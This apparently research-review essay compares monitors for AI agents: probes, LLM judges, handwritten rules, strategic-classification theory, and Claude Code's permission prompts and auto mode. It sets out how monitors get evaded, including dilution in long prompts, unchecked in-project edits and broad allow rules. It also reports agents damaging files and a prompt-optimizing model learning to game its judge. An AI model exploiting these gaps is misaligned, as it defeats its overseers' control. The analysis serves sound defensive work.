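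Even training on agents doesn't always carry over to a slightly different task. AgentDoG, a guard trained to assess complete runs, does so better than the general model it was built from, but *StepGuard* (2026) finds that it is worse than that model at judging single steps, which a monitor must do to stop an action in time. In *OSGuard* (2026), a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more unsafe computer actions than DeAction, a fine-tuned guard. Claude's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59, compared with 0.33 for DeAction. Claude still missed 52% of the unsafe actions, a far larger share than the judge in StepShield's test missed among rogue coding runs.

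When Anthropic filtered training data, it found that a fine-tuned model handled unfamiliar cases better than a prompted general model. The results above might suggest the opposite, because a prompted general model hasn't been fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples.

### Anthropic's comparison of data filters

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove information about weapons of mass destruction from the text on which Anthropic trains its models. O'Brien and colleagues had used a word list for much the same task. Chen and colleagues compared several ways to find the harmful documents:

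- a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a constitution
- a comparison of how well two language models predict a document, one of them specialised in harmful material
- a very cheap classifier based on pairs of adjacent words
- a list of names linked to such weapons, which scores a document by how densely the names occur

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary questions about chemistry and biology, and a version without safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions about weapons. The prompted model had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned model at 0.94. The researchers didn't score the name list this way because they meant it to catch only some kinds of harm.

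Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the entire training corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered real documents with the fine-tuned classifier in three ways: alone, with the prompted model as a second step, and with the name list flagging documents in parallel. They then trained models from scratch on the remaining documents and tested the models' knowledge.

Used alone, the fine-tuned classifier lowered the model's accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8% at the chosen threshold. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless abilities. Adding the name list brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted model made the filter worse, and knowledge about weapons was then slightly higher than with no filtering.

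Chen and colleagues suspect distribution shift, because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm in this field is too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn the distinctions from examples. The synthetic test may have favoured the prompted model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was grading documents it had written. A lead of 0.02 is also small enough to disappear for many reasons.

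The shift from synthetic to real documents reversed the order of the two learned methods, but it didn't make the simple rule the best. Chen and colleagues think the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of what the name list would have caught. That fits O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, in which a word list did about as well as a list combined with a classifier. Neither experiment shows that a name list would do worse than a classifier on real documents, because Chen and colleagues never trained a model on data filtered by the list alone. They didn't use the prompted model alone either, so its poor result applies only to its use as a second step.

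### Do simpler learned monitors hold up better?

If simple models were more robust to changing conditions, probes should do better than large judges on unfamiliar data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts and conversations, then tested them under a range of new conditions, including prompts that hid an attack request among up to a million tokens of harmless code.

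| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Redesigned probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
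| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

(The last column combines the error rates on all nine test sets, and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a miss.)

The simplest probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages its score over the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that score +5 each, the rest are harmless and score −1 each, and the probe flags any average above zero. If the prompt has 200 tokens, the average is +2 and the probe flags it. If it has 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1 and the probe misses the attack.

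Taking the highest score from any short stretch of text fixes this, but each stretch adds another chance of a false alarm, as each of the 13 steps does in a StepShield run. The second probe in the table caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The redesigned probe first passes the activations through a small neural network. It then uses learned weights to set how much each token counts within each stretch of ten tokens, and takes the highest result. This probe is more complex than a linear one, and it performed far better.

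According to the paper's text, another of the new probes beat all the language models, but Flash and Pro both have lower error in the paper's table of results. The margins of error are too wide to clearly rank the best probes against the two larger judges. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since started using probes of this kind in Gemini.

The other solution was to train the monitor on long prompts. This reduced one probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

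Other tests give mixed support for simpler classifiers. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin compared a linear probe with a small neural network that used the same activations. On held-out data sets, the linear probe had the higher overall AUC (0.912 compared with 0.841), but the network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 sets and tied on two. The linear probe had higher average accuracy because the network did badly on a few sets.

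Jiao and Anderson held out each of six agent benchmarks in turn. Their linear probe's average score dropped from 80.7 to 62.6, close to the 61.1 scored by AgentDoG, a fine-tuned guard with 4 billion parameters. A probe that combined several layers dropped from 86.2 to 65.7. The models lost accuracy but mostly kept their ranking, as in Miller and colleagues' image tests.

Sadhu and colleagues compared a probe on a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a classifier that only counts words and gives rare ones more weight. Both had an average AUC of 0.728 on 11 kinds of data that neither had trained on, but the probe was far better on cases about regulations (0.783 compared with 0.523), and the word counter was far better on questions about law (0.865 compared with 0.549). When the researchers withheld all the safety data or all the regulatory data from training, the probe did about as well as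 chance on the withheld data.

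## Adversaries who adapt to the monitor

Adversaries change a monitor's inputs to exploit its weaknesses, whereas a user who writes in Swahili or a company that moves a classifier to a new kind of data changes them for other reasons. The monitor's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to security.

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the ways to phrase a dangerous request. If the people sending such requests know nothing about the monitor, 1% of their requests get through. Someone who tries phrasings at random has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. A real adversary would also learn from each refusal. If the operator suspends an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success per account falls to about 5%. Halving the miss rate without limiting attempts would only reduce the chance of success in 100 attempts from 63% to 39%.

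In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out that a decision rule changes the relation between features and outcomes when people respond to it, whereas researchers who study distribution shift often assume that this relation stays the same while the mix of cases changes. The change in the relation is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

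### The cost of changing what a monitor measures

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues give the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting pupils by the number of books at home, parents can improve their children's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

They model this as a game. One player publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each case. The other player sees *f* and may change a case from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the second player makes the change whenever some acceptable *y* has

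*c*(*x*, *y*) < 2.

Suppose the school wants pupils with more than 100 books at home, and each extra book costs 0.04 on the same scale. Parents will buy up to 49 books to get a child in. If the school admits anyone with more than 100, families who started with 52 will get in. If it requires 150 instead, a family with 101 can still qualify by buying 49, but a family with 100 would need 50, which isn't worth the money. The school then makes every decision correctly, but many deserving families have to buy useless books.

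This solution usually won't work for monitors. It works because the deserving families also do what is needed to clear the higher bar. Somebody doing honest work with a coding agent has no idea where the bar is, so raising it would block more honest work. A monitor needs to measure something that is hard to change in a dangerous action and doesn't need to be changed in a harmless one.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a review, but removing the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of posting the review. The researchers roughly estimated how hard changes like these would be for a spammer and trained a classifier that took the estimates into account. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the estimates were quite inaccurate.

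The same question applies to anything an AI monitor might check: what would an adversary lose by changing it?

| What the monitor checks | What an adversary loses by changing it |
|---|---|
| The wording of a command | Almost nothing |
| The agent's explanation of the command | Almost nothing |
| The size of a single payment | Little, since small payments add up |
| The account that receives the money | The money, unless the adversary controls an approved account |
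| Whether the customer database still exists | The harm itself |

Whether these costs deter an adversary depends on what the adversary stands to gain. A check that costs $1,000 to get around will stop a prank but not a theft of $1 million.

The best classifier can be hard to find even when the costs are known. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general cost functions, even getting close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless the P ≠ NP conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve. The problem becomes manageable when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books.

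### How much weight to give data that people can change

A decision-maker can also keep a feature that people manipulate but rely on it less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. In their model, each person has a true quality *η* and an ability to game the system, *γ*. The decision-maker sees only

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *β* is the weight that the decision gives to *x*, and *m* is how easy *x* is to manipulate. The more the decision depends on *x*, the more people inflate it. The decision is *βx* plus a constant, and its error is its squared distance from *η*. If *η* and *γ* are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the expected error with the best constant is

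(1 − *β*)² + *m*²*β*⁴.

The first term comes from underweighting real differences in quality, and the second from differences in gaming ability. The table shows the results for *m* = 1.

| Policy | Weight *β* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1 |
| Fit the weight before anyone has a reason to game | 1 | 1 |
| Refit until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose the weight with gaming in mind | 0.59 | 0.29 |

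Using the weight fitted to honest data works no better than ignoring the data. Refitting recovers most of the loss, and planning for manipulation recovers a little more. Planning's advantage over refitting can be much larger when the worst candidates manipulate the most, as may happen when sellers of poor products buy fake reviews.

The best weight, 0.59, is hard to keep using. Once the decision-maker adopts it, people game less and the data become more reliable, so a new regression would give a weight of 0.74. Switching to that weight would increase gaming again.

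Take-the-best and tallying ignore information for a different reason, which matters less as data accumulate. Here the weight should shrink even with unlimited data. At *m* = 10, the best weight is only about 0.16. But this argument applies only to information that people can manipulate, so it isn't a reason to prefer rules with fewer cues in general.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders use applicants' phone activity to decide how much to lend them. One fraudster spent months testing a lender's system with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) recount this case in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* and describe an experiment on the same problem. They built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, and paid the participants every week.

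1. In the control weeks, people had no reason to change their behaviour, so the researchers could learn which habits went with traits such as a high income.
2. The researchers then paid people to change one habit at a time, for example by offering 12 shillings for each incoming call. This measured how easily people could change each habit. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours.
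3. Finally, they paid people according to what a rule guessed about them. One offer was up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the person had a high income. Some people saw the formula and others did not.

The researchers compared an ordinary regression with one that accounted for how people would respond, each limited to at most three features. In predicting income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 US cents for each text sent. The robust rule deducted 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to manipulate, and it replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over all the traits.

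| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule's error after disclosure was only 9% higher than the ordinary rule's error when that rule was secret. When nobody had a reason to game the rules, the robust rule's error was about 2% higher than the ordinary rule's.

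The result comes from real people with money at stake, which is rare in this field, but it has limits. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule predicted well to begin with. The difference between the rules wasn't statistically significant for income alone. Each challenge also lasted less than a week, while the fraudster with the SIM cards had months.

Björkegren and colleagues also used their data to simulate two common remedies. Dropping the most manipulable features reduced gaming but also removed useful information, and sometimes made predictions worse. Repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then deteriorated, and for predicting intelligence it ended up worse than no retraining.

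Few operators can run an experiment like this to measure costs, but rough guesses may be enough. The researchers asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments, and the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Based on figures in the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a rule built on those guesses would still have achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's predicted improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence.

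### Malware detectors that additions can't fool

More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get past a filter by adding words that are common in honest email. The filter combined evidence for and against spam, so enough innocent words could outweigh the spam. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro describe the same weakness in later systems in *More Is Never Less* (2026), including the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser and a detector of malicious PDFs, whose median score for malicious files fell from nearly 100% to about 33%. Google's averaging probe missed long attacks for a similar reason.

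A monotone classifier doesn't have this weakness. If *S* is the set of features in a file and *o* is anything that someone adds, its danger score *f* always satisfies

*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*).

A linear model with no negative weights is monotone, meaning that adding features can't lower its danger score. Suppose one feature adds 5 to the score and six harmless ones subtract 1 each. The total is −1, and the file passes. If harmless features can't subtract anything, the score stays at 5. A denylist that blocks on any match is also monotone, since added text can't cancel a match.

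The drawback is that a monotone classifier can't use evidence that an input is harmless. Herzog and colleagues measured this drawback on 224,965 Android apps, of which about a tenth were malware. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The second column of figures shows the share of previously caught malware that got past the detector after the strongest attack. For the last column, attackers altered all the malware, and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates.

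| Detector | F1, no attack | Caught malware that then got past | F1 when updated under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Linear, monotone | 23.6% | 0% | 23.6% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Decision trees, monotone | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |
| Older neural network | 37.5% | 100% | 17.4% |
| Older neural network, monotone | 13.1% | 0% | 13.1% |
| New neural network | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% |
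| New neural network, monotone | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

Without an attack, the monotone versions lost between about a fifth and two-thirds of their F1, a serious drawback for a company that adversaries seldom target. Even under attack, the older neural network did better without the constraint, as long as analysts kept labelling new cases. With the same labelling, the new network nearly caught up with its monotone version. But when attackers also kept their apps out of the sample that analysts labelled, its F1 fell to 30.3%, while the monotone version stayed at 38.4%.

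The new network lost the smallest share of its F1 partly because it uses more information than the other detectors, which use a fixed list of 10,000 features. For 32% of the malware, some harmless app had all of the malware's listed features, so a monotone detector couldn't flag the malware without flagging that app too. When Herzog and colleagues used every feature, including ones that first appeared after training, this share of the malware fell to 3%.

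Monotone scoring guarantees protection only against an adversary who adds features, not one who removes or disguises the dangerous ones. Because the wording of a command is easy to replace, monotone scoring would protect a monitor of text much less than a monitor of facts that an agent can't undo, such as having opened a confidential file.

### What intrusion detection adds

Antivirus programs and network monitors have long used signatures, handwritten patterns that match known attacks. Researchers proposed many alternatives based on machine learning, yet companies rarely used them to detect network break-ins. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson suggested several reasons: adversaries, the difficulty of learning from normal traffic alone, the high cost of errors, the gap between what is unusual and what is dangerous, the variety of network traffic, and the difficulty of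 testing. Most of these problems would remain even if nobody tried to evade detectors, so the long use of signatures is only weak evidence that they are harder to evade than learned detectors.

Herzog and colleagues describe lightweight learned detectors as a key first line of defence against malware, even though attackers can fool them. But malware researchers can collect plenty of labelled examples, which operators of AI agents can't yet do for dangerous actions.

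Supporters of signatures and other fixed rules say that people can read and repair them quickly. An adversary may be able to read them too, and look for whatever they leave out. How much quick repair helps depends on how quickly the adversary finds the next gap. If that takes *a* days on average, and the operator then needs *d* days to notice the gap and close it, the monitor is open for a share

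*d*/(*a* + *d*)

of the time. Suppose a word list takes a day to break and a day to repair. It is open half the time. A classifier that takes 30 days to break and 14 to retrain is open 32% of the time, despite the slower repair. If an automated adversary can break the word list in an hour, the list is open 96% of the time. A rule about something expensive to change, which takes a year to get around and a day to repair, is open 0.3% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why quick repair is a weak defence when the rule measures something that costs almost nothing to change.

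Keeping a monitor secret helps for a while. In Kenya, the ordinary rule did nearly as well when it was secret as it had when nobody had a reason to game it. But Hardt and colleagues warn that classifiers leak and that outsiders can often work them out from their decisions, as the fraudster with the SIM cards did. A classifier's weights are hard for anyone to read, including its operator, so nobody has a list of the errors that repeated probing might find. Red-teamers eventually found universal jailbreaks for one of Anthropic's classifier systems, which had done well in earlier tests.

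Classifiers have an advantage over word lists when the harm lies in the text itself. An adversary can easily reword instructions for making a poison to avoid the listed words, but the new version must still convey the same information to be of any use. A good classifier comes closer to detecting that information, so rewording is less likely to evade it.

### Simplicity or the choice of what to measure

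*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* offers a theoretical case for using simple rules against adversaries. It argues that a linear rule has the best worst-case performance when a decision-maker knows only some of the ways people could game the rule. An operator who faces a new AI agent has much the same problem. But a linear rule can weigh thousands of features, and the argument doesn't help to choose them. In the malware test, the strongest attack always defeated the ordinary linear detector, which was the simplest of the unconstrained detectors in the table.

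*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a detector that resists evasion, neither of which requires a simple model. One is to restrict the detector to features that are hard for an attacker to modify, which works with any classifier. The other is to use features that an attacker can only increase, together with a monotone classifier.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) provides more direct evidence. A conserved feature is one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function, like the link in a spam review. The paper reports such features in all three malware classifiers whose features were recorded as present or absent. Standard statistical methods for reducing the number of features didn't find the conserved ones, and the simplified classifiers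 weren't robust. Training classifiers with information about which features were conserved helped a good deal.

The features that best predict danger in old data may be ones that an attacker can drop without weakening the attack. This is a problem for a popular way of combining learning with rules, in which machine learning identifies the important features and people then write detectors by hand around them. Stanford lecture slides that draw on Sommer and Paxson's work suggest this approach. Somebody who understands the attack has to check which of the identified features the attacker needs.

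What a monitor measures therefore matters much more for evasion than how simple it is. The Kenyan experiment also suggests this, since both rules were limited to three features and differed in how they treated the ones that people could easily manipulate. Simplicity does help indirectly, because an engineer can go through a short rule and estimate how hard each condition would be to get around, which nobody can do for the billions of weights in a language model.

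Those estimates will need revising as AI agents improve. People in Kenya had to spend time and airtime to change how they used their phones, while an agent can rewrite a command in seconds. The difficulty of reaching a forbidden destination also depends on the agent's skill. Before July 2026, OpenAI's staff would probably have rated this as very difficult for agents whose only outside connection was a service that supplied software packages.

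## False alarms, and how rules and classifiers are combined

Even a monitor that nobody can evade is of little use if its operators stop believing its alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked out how easily this happens when monitors search a computer network's logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagines a small network that logs a million records and suffers two break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate of records with traces of a break-in is therefore about 20 in a million.

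Suppose a detector catches all 20 dangerous records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000. Two-thirds of its alarms are then correct. If it catches only 70% of the 20, the share of correct alarms falls only to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are correct, even if it catches all 20. When dangerous cases are this rare, the share of correct alarms depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Based on research on industrial plants, Axelsson expected most operators to have lost all faith in a detector by the time half of its alarms were false.

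Handwritten rules don't automatically solve this problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an earlier version of the paper, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even they could get down to one false alarm in 100,000 while catching at least half of all intrusions. In published tests that Axelsson later compared, the best system based on handwritten signatures came close to that standard, and so did two learned detectors. Two others, which flagged whatever was statistically unusual, raised false alarms at least ten times too often. The test may have been easy for the signature system, because the harmless traffic probably resembled what its designers had already seen.

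Real figures can be as bad as Axelsson's invented ones. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a company security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks.

### A million agent actions

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The table compares a judge that has Anthropic's published error rates with an invented narrow rule, which catches 10% of dangerous actions and flags 0.001% of harmless ones.

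| Monitor | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| Narrow rule | 10 | about 10 | 50% |

When 1% of actions were dangerous, in the first example of this kind, the same judge's precision was 67%.

Precision can't settle which monitor is better, because the rule misses 90 dangerous actions and the judge misses 17. That depends on what the errors cost. Let *π* be the base rate, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false-positive rate, *M* the cost of a miss and *A* the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per action is

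*πmM* + (1 − *π*)*fA*.

Writing this out for the rule (*r*) and the judge (*j*) and rearranging, the rule is cheaper when

*M*/*A* < [(1 − *π*)/*π*] × (*f*ⱼ − *f*ᵣ)/(*m*ᵣ − *m*ⱼ).

The right-hand side is the number of extra false alarms that the judge raises for each extra dangerous action it catches. Here it is about 3,990/73, or 55, so the rule is better if a miss is less than 55 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the cutoff would be about 0.5, and the judge would be better in almost any realistic case. If one in a million were dangerous, the cutoff would be about 5,500.

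The cost of an alarm depends on what happens next. If every alarm wakes an engineer, at a cost of $50, and the average miss does $1,000 of damage, the ratio of miss cost to alarm cost is 20 and the rule is cheaper. If the blocked agent just tries another approach, at a cost of ten cents, the ratio is 10,000 and the judge is much cheaper. An operator can therefore make a sensitive monitor worth running by reducing the cost of its false alarms, even if its accuracy stays the same.

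The formula also assumes that somebody stops every dangerous action the monitor flags. That assumption is often badly wrong when the alarm is a question that a busy person has to answer.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But Anthropic also found that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference lends some support to approving a whole plan at once, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce fatigue.

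According to Anthropic's figures, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) showed that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

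Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action, because the prompt may not contain what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever the script contains.

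Security teams respond to false alarms in much the same way, by adding exclusions to a rule for whatever keeps triggering it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of handwritten detection rules. One rule looks for programs that open the memory of a Windows process where intruders hunt for passwords, and its maintainers keep a growing list of permitted programs. Across the collection, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

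Each exclusion may have been sensible when it was written, but 64.1% of those based on a file's path would also exempt an intruder with no special privileges who picked the right filename. A fixed rule's low false-positive rate can therefore result from years of exclusions that also make the rule miss more attacks, and a test on old attacks may not reveal those misses.

### How auto mode decides

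Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most of Claude Code's prompts. It handles a proposed action in four steps:

1. A fixed allowlist passes tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. The user's own narrow allow rules also apply here.
2. Edits to files inside the project pass without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
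3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the judge. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking.
4. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The second stage cuts the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. In the million-action example, the first stage alone would catch 93 dangerous actions and raise 85,000 false alarms. Adding the second stage loses ten of those catches but removes 81,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. Both miss rates are rough because they come from the 52 real cases of overstepping. The full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

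Auto mode also makes false alarms less disruptive. When the judge blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every false alarm ended the session instead, a harmless session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of ending early.

Allow rules run before the judge, so anything they pass skips the judge, which is dangerous when the rules are broad. Many users had written very broad rules to save clicks. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes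 that its list of rules to ignore is bound to be incomplete.

The second step is open to the same objection. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones. Of all the actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which never reached the judge. For example, when the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited the underlying state files instead. Among the 160 actions that did reach the judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

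Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed the judge since. But improving the judge can't help with the unchecked edits, because it doesn't see them. The hybrid monitor in StepShield's test lost recall in the same way when its patterns marked steps as safe.

By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

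### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic compared its judge with 1,053 paid testers and published how often the two disagreed about the planted dangerous command. Those figures are enough to fill in this table.

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either the judge or the testers block commands would have stopped 943, only six more than the judge stopped alone. If the testers had caught the judge's misses at their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have added about 16, so the commands the judge missed were apparently harder for people too.

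Testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat. If a system sent the judge's alarms to reviewers this inattentive, they would stop only 11 of the 83 dangerous actions it flags in the million-action example. Someone who read the narrow rule's 20 alarms properly would stop nearly as many.

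The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The planted command was always clearly dangerous, so we can learn little from the study about ambiguous cases. The published comparison also doesn't include false alarms. An engineer guarding a real production system would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

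Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This difference is in the same direction but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### Ways to combine two monitors

The table shows what happens to the million actions under different arrangements, assuming the judge and the narrow rule make their mistakes independently. The last two rows add an invented allow rule that passes some actions without showing them to the judge. The narrow version passes 60% of harmless actions and 10% of dangerous ones, and the broad version passes 90% of harmless actions and 60% of dangerous ones.

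| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Actions the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 17 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Either may block | 15 | 4,010 | 999,980 |
| Block only if both agree | 92 | almost none | 20 |
| Narrow allow rule, then judge | 25 | 1,600 | 400,000 |
| Broad allow rule, then judge | 67 | 400 | 100,000 |

When either monitor can block an output on its own, the miss rates multiply and the false-positive rates roughly add. When both must flag an output to block it, the false-positive rates multiply, but more dangerous outputs are missed because either monitor can let through what the other flagged. Anthropic's two stages and the staged Constitutional Classifiers both block only when both stages flag an output, so their first stages need very high recall.

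If either monitor can block an action, their order does not affect the errors. Running the rule first only reduces the number of actions the judge must check, here by 20 in a million. Order matters if the first monitor can also allow actions without a check by the second. An allow rule saves much computation and removes many false alarms, but every dangerous action it allows is a miss, however good the judge is. The reduction in false alarms may also be smaller than in the table, because the judge would probably seldom have blocked the actions that are easy to put on an allowlist.

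A rule can also mark an output as uncertain instead of allowing or blocking it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each shell command on its structure, its type, the files it touches and any known dangerous patterns. Code allows low-scoring commands, blocks high-scoring ones, and sends most of those in between to a language-model judge. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless commands, the system had a false-positive rate of 0.91% and an F1 of 85.6%, which implies recall of about 76%. The judge added very little, since blocking the uncertain commands without it gave an F1 of 85.0%. It raised the average time per command from 0.34 to 2.32 milliseconds, which is still very fast.

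These results look less impressive at a realistic base rate. If 100 out of a million actions were dangerous, the same error rates would produce 76 correct alarms and about 9,100 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

The uncertain cases can go to a person instead. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a guard model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. One threshold sets how readily it asks, and changing that threshold can't turn a refusal into permission. At its most autonomous setting, the guard asks about at most 5% of the actions that it should simply execute. In the million-action example, that could still mean 50,000 needless questions. This problem is hard to see in the guard's test set, because more than a third of the test cases did call for a question.

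### Who may overrule whom

A rule and an LLM judge will sometimes disagree, so someone has to decide in advance which verdict stands. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a rule's rejection should always override a judge's approval. Either the rule or the judge can then block an output.

Wahi's evidence comes from systems that improve their own prompts. One model proposes a change, and code checks it for problems such as instructions to read files or too many added examples. If the change passes, a judge grades it, and the system applies it only if the judge approves. The system then reruns its tests and undoes the change if the score has dropped.

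The argument for giving code the last word is that a model that keeps trying will find the judge's mistakes. In one of Wahi's systems, the proposing model learned to fill its explanations with terms that made the judge more likely to accept them. The share of explanations accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no improvement in the work. A judge's miss rate on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how often it will approve something bad from a model that is learning to get past it. Code has gaps too, since a scan for forbidden instructions finds only the phrasings that somebody thought of, but the proposing model can't get it to ignore a match.

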